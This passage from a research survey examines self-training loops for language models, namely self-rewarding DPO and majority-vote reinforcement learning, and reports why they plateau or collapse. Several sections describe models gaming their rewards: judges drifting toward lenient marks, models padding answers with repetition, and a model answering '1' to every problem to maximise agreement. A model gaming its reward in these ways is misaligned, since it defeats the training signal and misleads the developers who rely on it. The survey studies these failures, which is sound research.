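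Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness systematically in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning, with the two sets of labels uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were ensembles of probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The methods included bootstrapped prompting, a relative of ICM that uses less compute, in which the model labels examples, sees those labels in its prompt and labels again.

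Canavan and colleagues also added distractions to solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. This suggests that these methods find whichever distinction is most prominent to the model. The methods therefore seem to have the wrong objective, although the researchers didn't train the model on the labels or test ICM itself.

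Some of the probes that Canavan and colleagues evaluated find a direction in the activations along which a claim and its negation get opposite, confident scores. The reversed direction works equally well, so the method can't determine which end means "true". To evaluate these probes, the researchers had to choose the end that agreed better with the correct labels. One bit of external signal is enough to make that choice, but it doesn't help if the direction represents politics instead of truth.

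*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to predict how people from different countries answer survey questions. For each of the three countries with the worst predictions, a person supplied the real answers to the four questions on which the model was least confident. ICM then kept those answers fixed and relabelled the rest. Accuracy rose substantially, by 33% for Nigeria, while the coherence score fell. The less accurate labels had scored higher, so a more thorough search under the original score would not have found the better ones. The target was opinion rather than fact, and the other countries showed no significant change. But the experiment has the same structure as the example with negative $h$, and a constraint from outside the model improved the labels.

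### Errors on which samples agree

Models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time they are sampled. Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and looked for errors that all fifteen repeated. These errors were as common or more common in larger models, and a standard detector that treats disagreement among samples as a sign of error did worse than chance on them. Ding (2026) found that when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer to a hard science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of that agreement depended on the position of an option rather than its content, since shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%.

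The same thing happens in newer models on easier questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then sampled three more answers to each question. All three matched the original answer on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did. With so few errors, the rates are very uncertain, but the results show that a unanimous vote can be wrong even when a model is right more than 90% of the time.

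One might expect reasoning to help, because a model that works through a problem has more chances to notice a contradiction. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. The weights are identical in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same,

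$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If six of eight wrong samples say 55 and two say 53, $C$ is 0.57.

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. The comparisons covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. On MATH-500, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model. When Althoubi compared only problems that produced errors both with and without reasoning, it still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, by a median of 0.12. This restriction matters because reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the errors that remain might come from harder problems.

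These measurements alone don't identify which case applies, because agreement on one question doesn't show how the true answer would score. However, with reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The model's weights were enough to solve the problems that improved when it used more computation, so the original errors on them resemble failures of search. The remaining errors are more concentrated, as they would be if the model's own judgment favoured them.

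A result about confidence supports the same conclusion. In the 8B model, final answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. With reasoning on, a loop that used this probability as its self-reward would therefore have a negative $h$, and training would strengthen the false answers. Althoubi also found that none of seven ways of weighting votes by confidence reliably beat a plain majority on any of the eight models he tested.

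The two effects of reasoning roughly cancelled in his voting experiments. On MATH-500, taking a majority of eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, whether or not the models reasoned. The effects might not cancel in a training loop. Reasoning would produce fewer wrong majorities, but those majorities would tend to be larger. When the majority was wrong, the loop would therefore start further inside the false answer's basin of attraction, with fewer dissenting samples to pull it out.

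## What rounds of DPO and self-rewarding have shown

Most experiments with repeated preference training stop after two to four rounds, too few to show where a loop ends. In one experiment that ran for five rounds, the model's accuracy rose after the first round but ended well below its starting value.

The usual measure of progress is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. For each request, a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's and picks the better one. Such judges favour long answers, so many studies report a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. Neither win rate measures truth, because the judge has no answer key. Some of the studies also report accuracy on questions with known answers, which is more informative about truth.

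### Always preferring the newest answer

The simplest preference loop uses no judge to pick the winning answers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, a trait such as superstitious optimism and then ran repeated cycles of DPO, with the latest model's answers as winners and the original model's answers as losers. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the answers expressed the trait.

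When each cycle continued from the last model, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone both grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, they grew only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large data set, and that growth stopped after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues use the model that starts each cycle as the reference policy, so restarting also fixes the reference. The two-answer calculation for majority votes showed the same contrast between a moving and a fixed reference.

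Another experiment used ordinary supervised training on the model's own answers, restarting from the original model each cycle. With enough data, the trait kept roughly the same strength for at least 20 cycles, which is close to a fixed point. The traits tested were mostly ones of tone and outlook, so false factual beliefs might behave differently.

### The model's written verdict

Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations of self-rewarding on Llama 2 70B, but the first is supervised training on human examples. Their main results therefore cover two rounds of DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942, with new prompts each time. They also give a win rate for a third round.

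*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the judge as well. The model scores its own answers, then acts as a "meta-judge" by comparing two of its judgments of the same answer. DPO trains it on pairs of answers and on pairs of judgments. The experiment ran four rounds on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 5,000 prompts per round, but only the first two trained the judge. A comparison run used plain self-rewarding. When several answers had similar scores, both runs chose the shortest as the winner.

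| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | 23.0 | |
| Llama 3 8B, self-rewarding (length-controlled) | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, with judge training (length-controlled) | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

The gains on Llama 2 shrank from 5.4 and 5.1 points to 2.5, and Yuan and colleagues expected them to stop. They also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models again did better. But the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552 over the first two rounds, and this win rate doesn't correct for length. Over the same rounds, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%.

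Llama 2 also became a slightly better judge. Its ranking of two answers matched the human ranking 78.7% of the time before DPO, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Most of the improvement came before DPO, when supervised training on 1,630 examples of judging, chosen to agree with human rankings, raised the figure from 65.1% to 78.7%. The test contained only 541 examples, so the gains from DPO could be partly noise.

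Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model, Claude 2, to help decide when to end a round. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the current model's answers with those from the previous checkpoint. Without that check, a round could have continued past its best point.

In the Llama 3 experiment, the judges improved much less than the answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares their rankings of 170 pairs of answers from the original model with GPT-4's rankings. The original model agreed with GPT-4 on 56% of the pairs, where chance is 50%. After four rounds, the model with judge training agreed on 57% and the plain self-rewarding model on 53%. When each model picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with its choice about 64% of the time in both runs. A weak judge can still improve a model if its errors cancel over many pairs, as they did in Wilson and colleagues'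 experiments, but errors it makes consistently don't cancel.

The meta-judge developed one such error, a preference for higher marks. It chose the higher of two marks 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds of training, the judge's average mark for the same model's answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, so the judge had become more lenient. Training made higher marks more common because the meta-judge favored them, and the judge became less able to tell good answers apart.

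### The implicit DPO reward

A model trained with DPO can also rank answers without writing a verdict. Its implicit reward for an answer is $\beta\,d_\theta(y)$, where $d_\theta(y)$ is the change in the answer's log-probability relative to the reference policy. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in a method called DICE, with the previous round's model as the reference. Apart from a correction for length, the winner is the answer whose log-probability rose most in the last round.

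If each round maximises this reward exactly, with the same $\beta$ and no length correction, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}$$

so every round repeats the previous round's change in log-odds. Suppose a first round of DPO on people's preferences raises the probability of 55 from 0.40 to 0.50. The next three rounds raise it to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77. The model didn't favour 55 at the start, but an error in the original preferences was enough to set the direction. Any state can be a fixed point of this loop, because a round that changes nothing gives every answer the same reward. None is stable, since a small change repeats itself every round.

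DICE uses only the best and worst of 16 sampled answers, so the formula is a rough guide. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of 9,600 pairs each on two models already trained with DPO. Zephyr 7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7%, and a Llama 3 8B model's rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%. They saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained only on its own rankings may keep reinforcing its current belief. Zephyr did best when half the pairs came from the original preference data, though this mixture made little difference in the first round, where Zephyr reached 18.9% without the old data. With the old data alone, it scored 13.4% after one round and 5.0% after two, so the old preferences helped only in combination with new answers.

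Wang and colleagues, whose convergence theorem doesn't account for the changing samples, ran a similar loop for longer. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters, and measured the implicit reward relative to the original model. After supervised training on 3,400 human examples, the models ranked their own answers to prompts from a set of 21,000. Many of the prompts were training questions from five tests of science, social reasoning and school mathematics, and the score is average accuracy on those tests.

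Their method, CREAM, asks how far to trust each round's rankings. The current model and its predecessor both rank five answers to each question, and $C$ is the average share of answer pairs that they put in the same order. The loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ is then

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

This is a soft label, which treats $C$ as the probability that the winner is better. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, the resulting loss stops falling once the model's implied preference for the winner reaches $C$. With $\beta=0.1$ that limit is loose. At $C=0.92$, one round may still multiply the odds of the winner over the loser by about $e^{24}$.

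| Average accuracy on five tests (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, plain self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3, external ranking | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | | | |
| Llama 2, plain self-rewarding | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | | | |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 | | | |
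| Llama 2, external ranking | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | | | |

Plain self-rewarding improved Llama 3 for one round and then made it increasingly worse, while Llama 2 got worse immediately. Performance also fell, starting in the first round, when written verdicts replaced the implicit reward. CREAM avoided the collapse, but part of its advantage may come from restraining change in general. A simple penalty on large changes in preference, with no consistency check, brought Llama 3 to 81.8% after two rounds.

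It is also unclear how CREAM's first round worked. Wang and colleagues report an average $C$ of 0.39 for it, but another of their tables gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same pair of models. If 0.39 is right, the loss was lowest when the model preferred the answer it had ranked lower. Llama 3's accuracy still rose by 1.5 points in that round, so the rankings may have contributed little to the gain.

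Consistent rankings weren't necessarily correct. By the second round, CREAM's successive Llama 3 models ranked 92% of answer pairs the same way, yet their accuracy on pairs with a known ranking was at most 70%. If both figures applied to the same pairs, both models would have ranked at least 22% of them incorrectly.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge using its consistency over time. For each pair of answers, the average of the judge's current votes, each −1 or 1, is added to the average of its past labels for that pair. The sign of the sum becomes the new label. Combined with a reward for consistent explanations, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests of judging from 70.9 to 73.5 without human labels, compared with 72.5 for training on labelled data.

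However, the rule makes early errors hard to correct. If the first label is wrong, the past average is −1, and even a unanimous vote for the right answer only brings the total to zero, so training skips the pair. The label can become correct only after such a vote.

### Known answers and separate reward models

The external rankings in the table come from a separate reward model and the known answers to the training questions. For Llama 2, they made a 19-point difference after two rounds. Plain self-rewarding used the same starting model and prompts, so its poor rankings probably caused the decline. For Llama 3 the difference was small, and accuracy slipped in the second round even with external rankings.

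Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, judged a model's solutions only by whether they matched known answers. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Solutions with the right final answer became winners and the others losers, giving 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. The loss included an extra term that raises the probability of the winning solution. Without this term, accuracy after one round was only 61.8%, because DPO can widen the gap in probability between two answers while making both less likely.

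Reinforcement learning with known answers can level off just as early. In *EvoCoT* (2025), the model writes reasoning that leads to the known answer and then trains on progressively harder versions of the task. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 51.2 to 53.5, then fell to 52.9. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly in the first round and declined in the next two, perhaps because it couldn't write good enough reasoning even when given the answer.

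A reward model can keep the win rate rising for longer, but the model being trained also learns the reward model's bias toward long answers. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. The first round used existing GPT-4 rankings, and the other two used the model's own answers, ranked by the reward model Starling-RM-34B. By the third round, answers averaged 5,600 characters, about three times the length of GPT-4's. The raw win rate was 57.6%, but the length-controlled win rate was 45.5%.

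With a length penalty from the second round on, answers stayed near 2,000 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7% to 29.4%, 42.1% and 50.5% over three rounds. The gain shrank from 12.7 points in the second round to 8.4 in the third. Between the first and third rounds, accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 73.7% to 65.8%, even as the win rate assigned by the judge rose.

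A separate judge can give worse results than having the model judge its own answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also tried Starling-RM-34B as the judge, and after one round the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model ranked its own answers. The reward model's preference for long answers may again have been the reason.

### What a plateau shows

A score can stop rising because the model has reached a fixed point, because the loop has used up the prompts the model could still learn from, because the winning and losing answers have become too similar, or because the test no longer registers improvement. The cleanest experiment would start from the stalled model and change the prompts, the answer pairs or the test one at a time. These studies don't do that, but several contain comparisons that help narrow down the cause.

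The 0.6-point gain in the last round of plain self-rewarding on Llama 3 8B could be noise. A win rate near 35% on 805 requests has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so the true change could be a gain of a couple of points or a small loss.

CREAM offers the most direct test for a fixed point because successive models rank the same answers. If a round left the model unchanged, the two rankings would be identical and $C$ would be 1. In the last two comparisons, $C$ was 0.89 and then 0.81, so up to a fifth of the answer pairs were still changing order. The model was therefore still changing, although its average accuracy changed by less than a point per round.

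In the plain self-rewarding run on Llama 3, accuracy rose by 0.8 points in the first round, then fell by 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points in the next four. The first two rounds alone would have looked like a plateau. The growing losses look more like movement away from an unstable point than toward a stable one. Repeated prompts may have contributed, since each CREAM round used about 9,600 prompts from a set of 21,000, and the plain run probably did the same.

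A likely explanation for the plateau on GSM8K is that too few problems still produced wrong answers. Pang and colleagues used the same problems every round and dropped any that the model answered correctly in every sample. With 30 samples, a problem that the model solves 99% of the time would be dropped about 74% of the time. In the last two rounds, they made the sampling more random to try to get enough wrong answers.

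They also tested whether the later rounds helped only because they supplied more pairs. Doubling the pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%, so updating the model before collecting new pairs helped more than just adding pairs. They didn't test exhaustion directly by adding new problems at the end. But the final model hadn't reached a fixed point where it always gives the same answer to a problem. On test problems, it scored 81.6% with a single answer and 88.7% with a majority vote over 32 answers, so its samples still disagreed on some of them.

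*ImProver 2* (2026) offers a similar explanation for formal proofs. Its model learns from proofs it has rewritten to make them shorter or more modular. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, after which performance levelled off or fell. The paper attributes this to saturation, because the model had already learned the most common useful rewrites and the remaining examples were narrower or noisier. This is plausible, but testing it would require fresh proofs.

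Similar pairs can stop training even when there is more to learn. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the difference between the answers' implicit rewards. If the two answers have nearly the same internal representation, the bracket is close to zero and the pair teaches almost nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this over successive rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B. The difference in quality between winners and losers, as marked by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size.

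"Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models" takes losing answers from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's. Winning answers can also come from a temporary model trained one step ahead. With the same computing budget, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for plain self-rewarding. The plain loop had therefore not reached the limit of what the model could score on this test. Because the method changes both winners and losers, the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

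Keeping the pairs different also removes a possible safeguard, because a loop that stalls when its answers become similar may stop before it amplifies an error. In Roe and colleagues' loop, the losing answers always come from the original model, so the pairs become easier to tell apart as the trait grows.

The choice of test can hide a decline as well as a gain. In Liu and colleagues' experiment without a length penalty, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 29.6% after ordinary single-round DPO to 45.5% after three rounds. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more technical requests that is also judged by a model, the score fell from 22.1% to 18.1%. None of the win rates is near 100%, so scores on AlpacaEval 2 could still rise, whereas the self-rewarding judge's average mark of 4.7 out of 5 was already close to the maximum.

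A falling score can result from the choice of reference policy rather than from a bad judge. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% against GPT-4.1-nano in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. Using an average of earlier models as the reference policy raised the third-round rate to 31.6%, and using a weighted average raised it to 38.8%.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that performance can collapse even when a program checks the answers. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on coding tasks with a basic form of reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt peaked within tens of steps and then collapsed, and this pattern recurred over ten successive training runs. Penalties on parameter changes didn't prevent the collapse. For the 7B model,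 stopping each run before the collapse led to a higher peak.

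## What happens when label-free training is run for longer

Reinforcement learning on majority votes or confidence shows much more of how a self-improvement loop develops than repeated DPO does. Each step is one small update, but a run can contain a thousand of them, compared with two to four rounds of DPO. Most experiments use mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers keep the answers out of training and can compare the reward with them throughout the run.

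In these runs, accuracy first rises about as fast as it does when models are trained on correct answers. On a large set of hard problems, it then usually falls while the reward keeps rising, and some models end up giving the same answer to every question. On a small set, the answers stop changing while some are still wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al., whose theorem predicts that majority-vote training ends at the answer the model gave most often at the start, also ran the training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems. One run rewarded the majority answer, and another rewarded the correct answer.

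At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the other run on three sets of test problems. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell. Its rewards also agreed with the correct answers less often, so the model was increasingly rewarded for wrong answers.

Similar accuracy early on can hide a difference in what the models have learned. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems for 20 steps, using either majority votes or correct answers as the reward. On MATH-500, the accuracy of single answers rose by 24 points with majority votes and 26 with correct answers. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose by only 3 points with majority votes and by 10 with correct answers. Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answers more reliably, while training on correct answers also corrected more of its wrong majority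 answers.

He and colleagues varied four training settings for each of five rewards, and nearly every configuration eventually got worse. Taking more samples makes a vote more reliable, but it also made the collapse happen sooner. Majority-vote training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A penalty for departing from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, but it was so weak ($\beta=0.005$) that an exact update would multiply the odds on the winning answer by $e^{200}$. A stronger penalty might still help. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

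The starting model also affected how soon training collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For another 1.5B Qwen model, which DeepSeek had already trained on worked reasoning, more than 80% of rewards were still correct at the end of the run. In both pairs of models that He and colleagues compared for size, the larger model collapsed sooner.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of earlier training. With self-generated rewards, the study's Qwen models made gains in mathematics and science that carried over to new problems, while its Llama models failed to generalise in any of three subjects. Llama 3.2 3B also generalised after extra pretraining on mathematics and supervised training on written-out reasoning.

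He et al. use the timing of collapse to predict how well a model will learn from correct answers. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards match the correct ones. Across seven models, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, it ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, and finding the step took less than a fifth as much computation as that training. The researchers say the measure needs no correct answers, but their definition requires comparing the rewards with correct ones.

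### How different rewards fail

The five rewards led to three kinds of failure. One reward was the probability of the whole solution, which falls with every extra token, so the model learned to write overly short solutions.

Two other rewards averaged the model's certainty over the tokens. Averaging removes the advantage of short solutions, but repeated text is easy to predict, so the model padded its solutions with repetition.

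Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. Majority voting counts only final answers, so it doesn't directly reward brevity or repetition.

Terse or repetitive text shows that the score is flawed, but the model's beliefs may not have changed. Majority voting is therefore the better test of whether a loop ends in false beliefs.

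### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 mathematics model. They call the method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 solutions to each.

On two smaller problem sets, SRT did about as well as training with correct answers. On DAPO, accuracy roughly doubled in the first 400 to 600 steps, peaking at three quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then fell. A full pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps at this batch size, so the decline began before the model had trained on every problem once.

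After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with "1" surrounded by unrelated words. The reward had jumped when accuracy collapsed. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger and newer model, also collapsed on DAPO.

The objective allows this outcome. If all 32 solutions to a problem agree, they get the full reward whether their answer is correct, plausible but wrong, or just "1". These states score equally, as do the two consistent sets of answers in the three-statement example at $h=0$. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, learning one fixed answer may be easier for a model than learning the mathematics.

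### Why larger problem sets collapse

He et al. ran majority-vote training on six subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but on 512 or more it collapsed, with the reward rising while accuracy fell. When they repeated the runs on the three smallest subsets with three random seeds, training collapsed in every run on 512 problems and in none on 32.

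Repetition can't be the cause. With 32 problems per step, the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about 38 times in the set of 512. He and colleagues also found that training was stable on a test set of 40 problems without the answers, as did Shafayat and colleagues with 30. In the 30-problem run, the model's solutions came to agree on nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high.

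He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model's divergence from the original was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Their suggestion doesn't explain why a larger set would push the model towards giving the same answer to every problem.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with the same two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds on A for problem $i$ are $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$. The parameter $u_i$ affects only that problem, while $v$ affects all of them, like a general preference for a certain number. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the problems share $v$. With three samples per vote, average training gives

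$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,\qquad F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of A, $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The first term makes the model more certain of its favourite answer to each problem. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term moves all problems in the same direction, at a speed that doesn't depend on $N$.

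If the model initially favours A on half the problems and B on the other half, $\langle F\rangle$ starts at zero. Sampling noise then creates a small imbalance, which grows as long as most of the probabilities lie between 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, the probabilities take longer to leave that range, so the imbalance has more time to grow. If it outgrows the model's preferences on individual problems, the model gives the same answer to all of them.

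In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$, collapse became likely at 189 problems when the model initially gave its favourites a probability of 54%, at 536 problems when it gave them 62%, and at 8,740 when it gave them 75%. The model never collapsed when it started above 79%. These thresholds depend on $\lambda$, so the fact that 536 is close to He and colleagues' threshold is not evidence for the theory.

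Better evidence comes from a small neural network that Ding trained to compare sums of digits. One version cancelled any change that would shift all answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared shift back, collapse returned. But predictions based on the network before training matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test the theory on a pretrained language model.

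### Delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO with its correct answers and stopped training when accuracy on that 1% peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at about the same step.

They also tried taking the majority votes once, from the original model, and using those labels throughout training. Training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT. Where the original majority was wrong, the label stays wrong, but the rewarded answers no longer change if the model drifts towards answering "1".

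Fixed labels aren't always enough, though. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues reused both the original labels and the original solutions for 1,024 updates, and test accuracy fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues had the model write new solutions at every step, which may explain why their results differed.

Shafayat and colleagues' third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by the original model's accuracy or by how often its answers agreed, which can be measured without correct answers. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy was close to that from training on the full set with correct answers. This fits Ding's theory, in which problems with confident answers resist a shared shift. But agreement on these problems quickly levelled off at around 90%, leaving little to learn, and Shafayat and colleagues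 say longer training could still cause a collapse.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes collapse to a shortcut that lets a model increase agreement by making the final answer's tokens more predictable, without improving the reasoning before them. Its method still uses the vote as the reward but leaves the answer's tokens out of the update. When the model trained on test questions without their answers, the method prevented collapse and scored 4.24 points higher than plain majority voting.

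Of these remedies, only early stopping and choosing easy problems by accuracy use correct answers. The remedies can keep training stable, but they don't make the labels correct.

### Settling on a wrong answer

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. They checked the answer the model gave when it chose the most likely token at each step. Over the course of 100 updates, this answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether or not it was correct.

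Even the three changes are consistent with sharpening, because this way of choosing an answer can miss the highest-reward solution. The highest-reward sample was usually correct from early on for the two problems that improved, but kept switching between correct and wrong for the one that got worse.

A more puzzling result comes from He and colleagues, who chose six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two problems it hadn't been trained on. Both test answers went from wrong to right. Wilson and colleagues' explanation, that errors on different questions cancel within a batch, can't apply here because each batch contained a single problem.

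The choice of test problems probably explains much of it. The model had already improved on the same two problems when it trained on them directly, so it already tended to give their correct solutions the highest reward. Becoming more certain in general may have been enough to make it produce those solutions. This kind of transfer is plausible because Wilson and colleagues found that an update computed from one problem changes this model's output on another problem more than half as much as it changes the output on the first. If the model's highest-reward solution to a test problem were wrong, the same transfer would presumably strengthen the error.

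In the clearest case of settling on false answers, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its most frequent answer before training was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In the first steps, one or two votes were occasionally right. After 100 steps, the majority was wrong on every problem and agreement was still increasing. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose nonetheless. Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the gain doesn't show that the wrong answers taught the model any mathematics.

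| Majority-vote run | Answers to training problems | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, 17,398 problems | "1" to everything | Rose, then collapsed |
| He and colleagues, 32 random problems | Consistent and often correct | Stable |
| He and colleagues, 32 problems with wrong majorities | Consistent and wrong | Rose |

In the long runs on large problem sets, models collapsed into degenerate output, while the runs on small sets show that a model can settle on plausible false answers. Collapse is easy to notice, and a collapsed model's answers no longer depend on the question, so they hardly count as beliefs about it. A model that has settled on false answers still responds sensibly to each question, and its average test score may even improve.

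Wrong answers can also spread in a larger run before any collapse. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the gap between the reward and the true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, so by the end at least 15% of the solutions agreed with a wrong majority. In the run trained with the correct answers, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

None of these experiments trained a language model on a large set of questions that share one misconception, such as the school rounding rule. Ding's result with a small network suggests what could happen if a developer prevented only the obvious kind of collapse. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across each batch. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had become confident in a different rule that used both answers equally often but was unrelated to the sums.

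## What self-training does to factuality, calibration and admitting ignorance

A model can solve more mathematics problems while becoming overconfident in its wrong answers or less likely to say that it doesn't know. Few studies of self-training measure these aspects of honesty, and most of those train the model only once. Some studies that report many rounds prompt the model repeatedly instead of retraining it.

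### Factuality with the model as judge

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran one round of DPO on Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B. The model writes several answers to a question and is then prompted to judge whether each one is true. An answer's score is the probability the model gives to "true". The top-scoring answers become the preferred examples for DPO, and the rest become the rejected ones. For biographies, GPT-3.5 first splits the text into single claims, and the score is the average over the claims.

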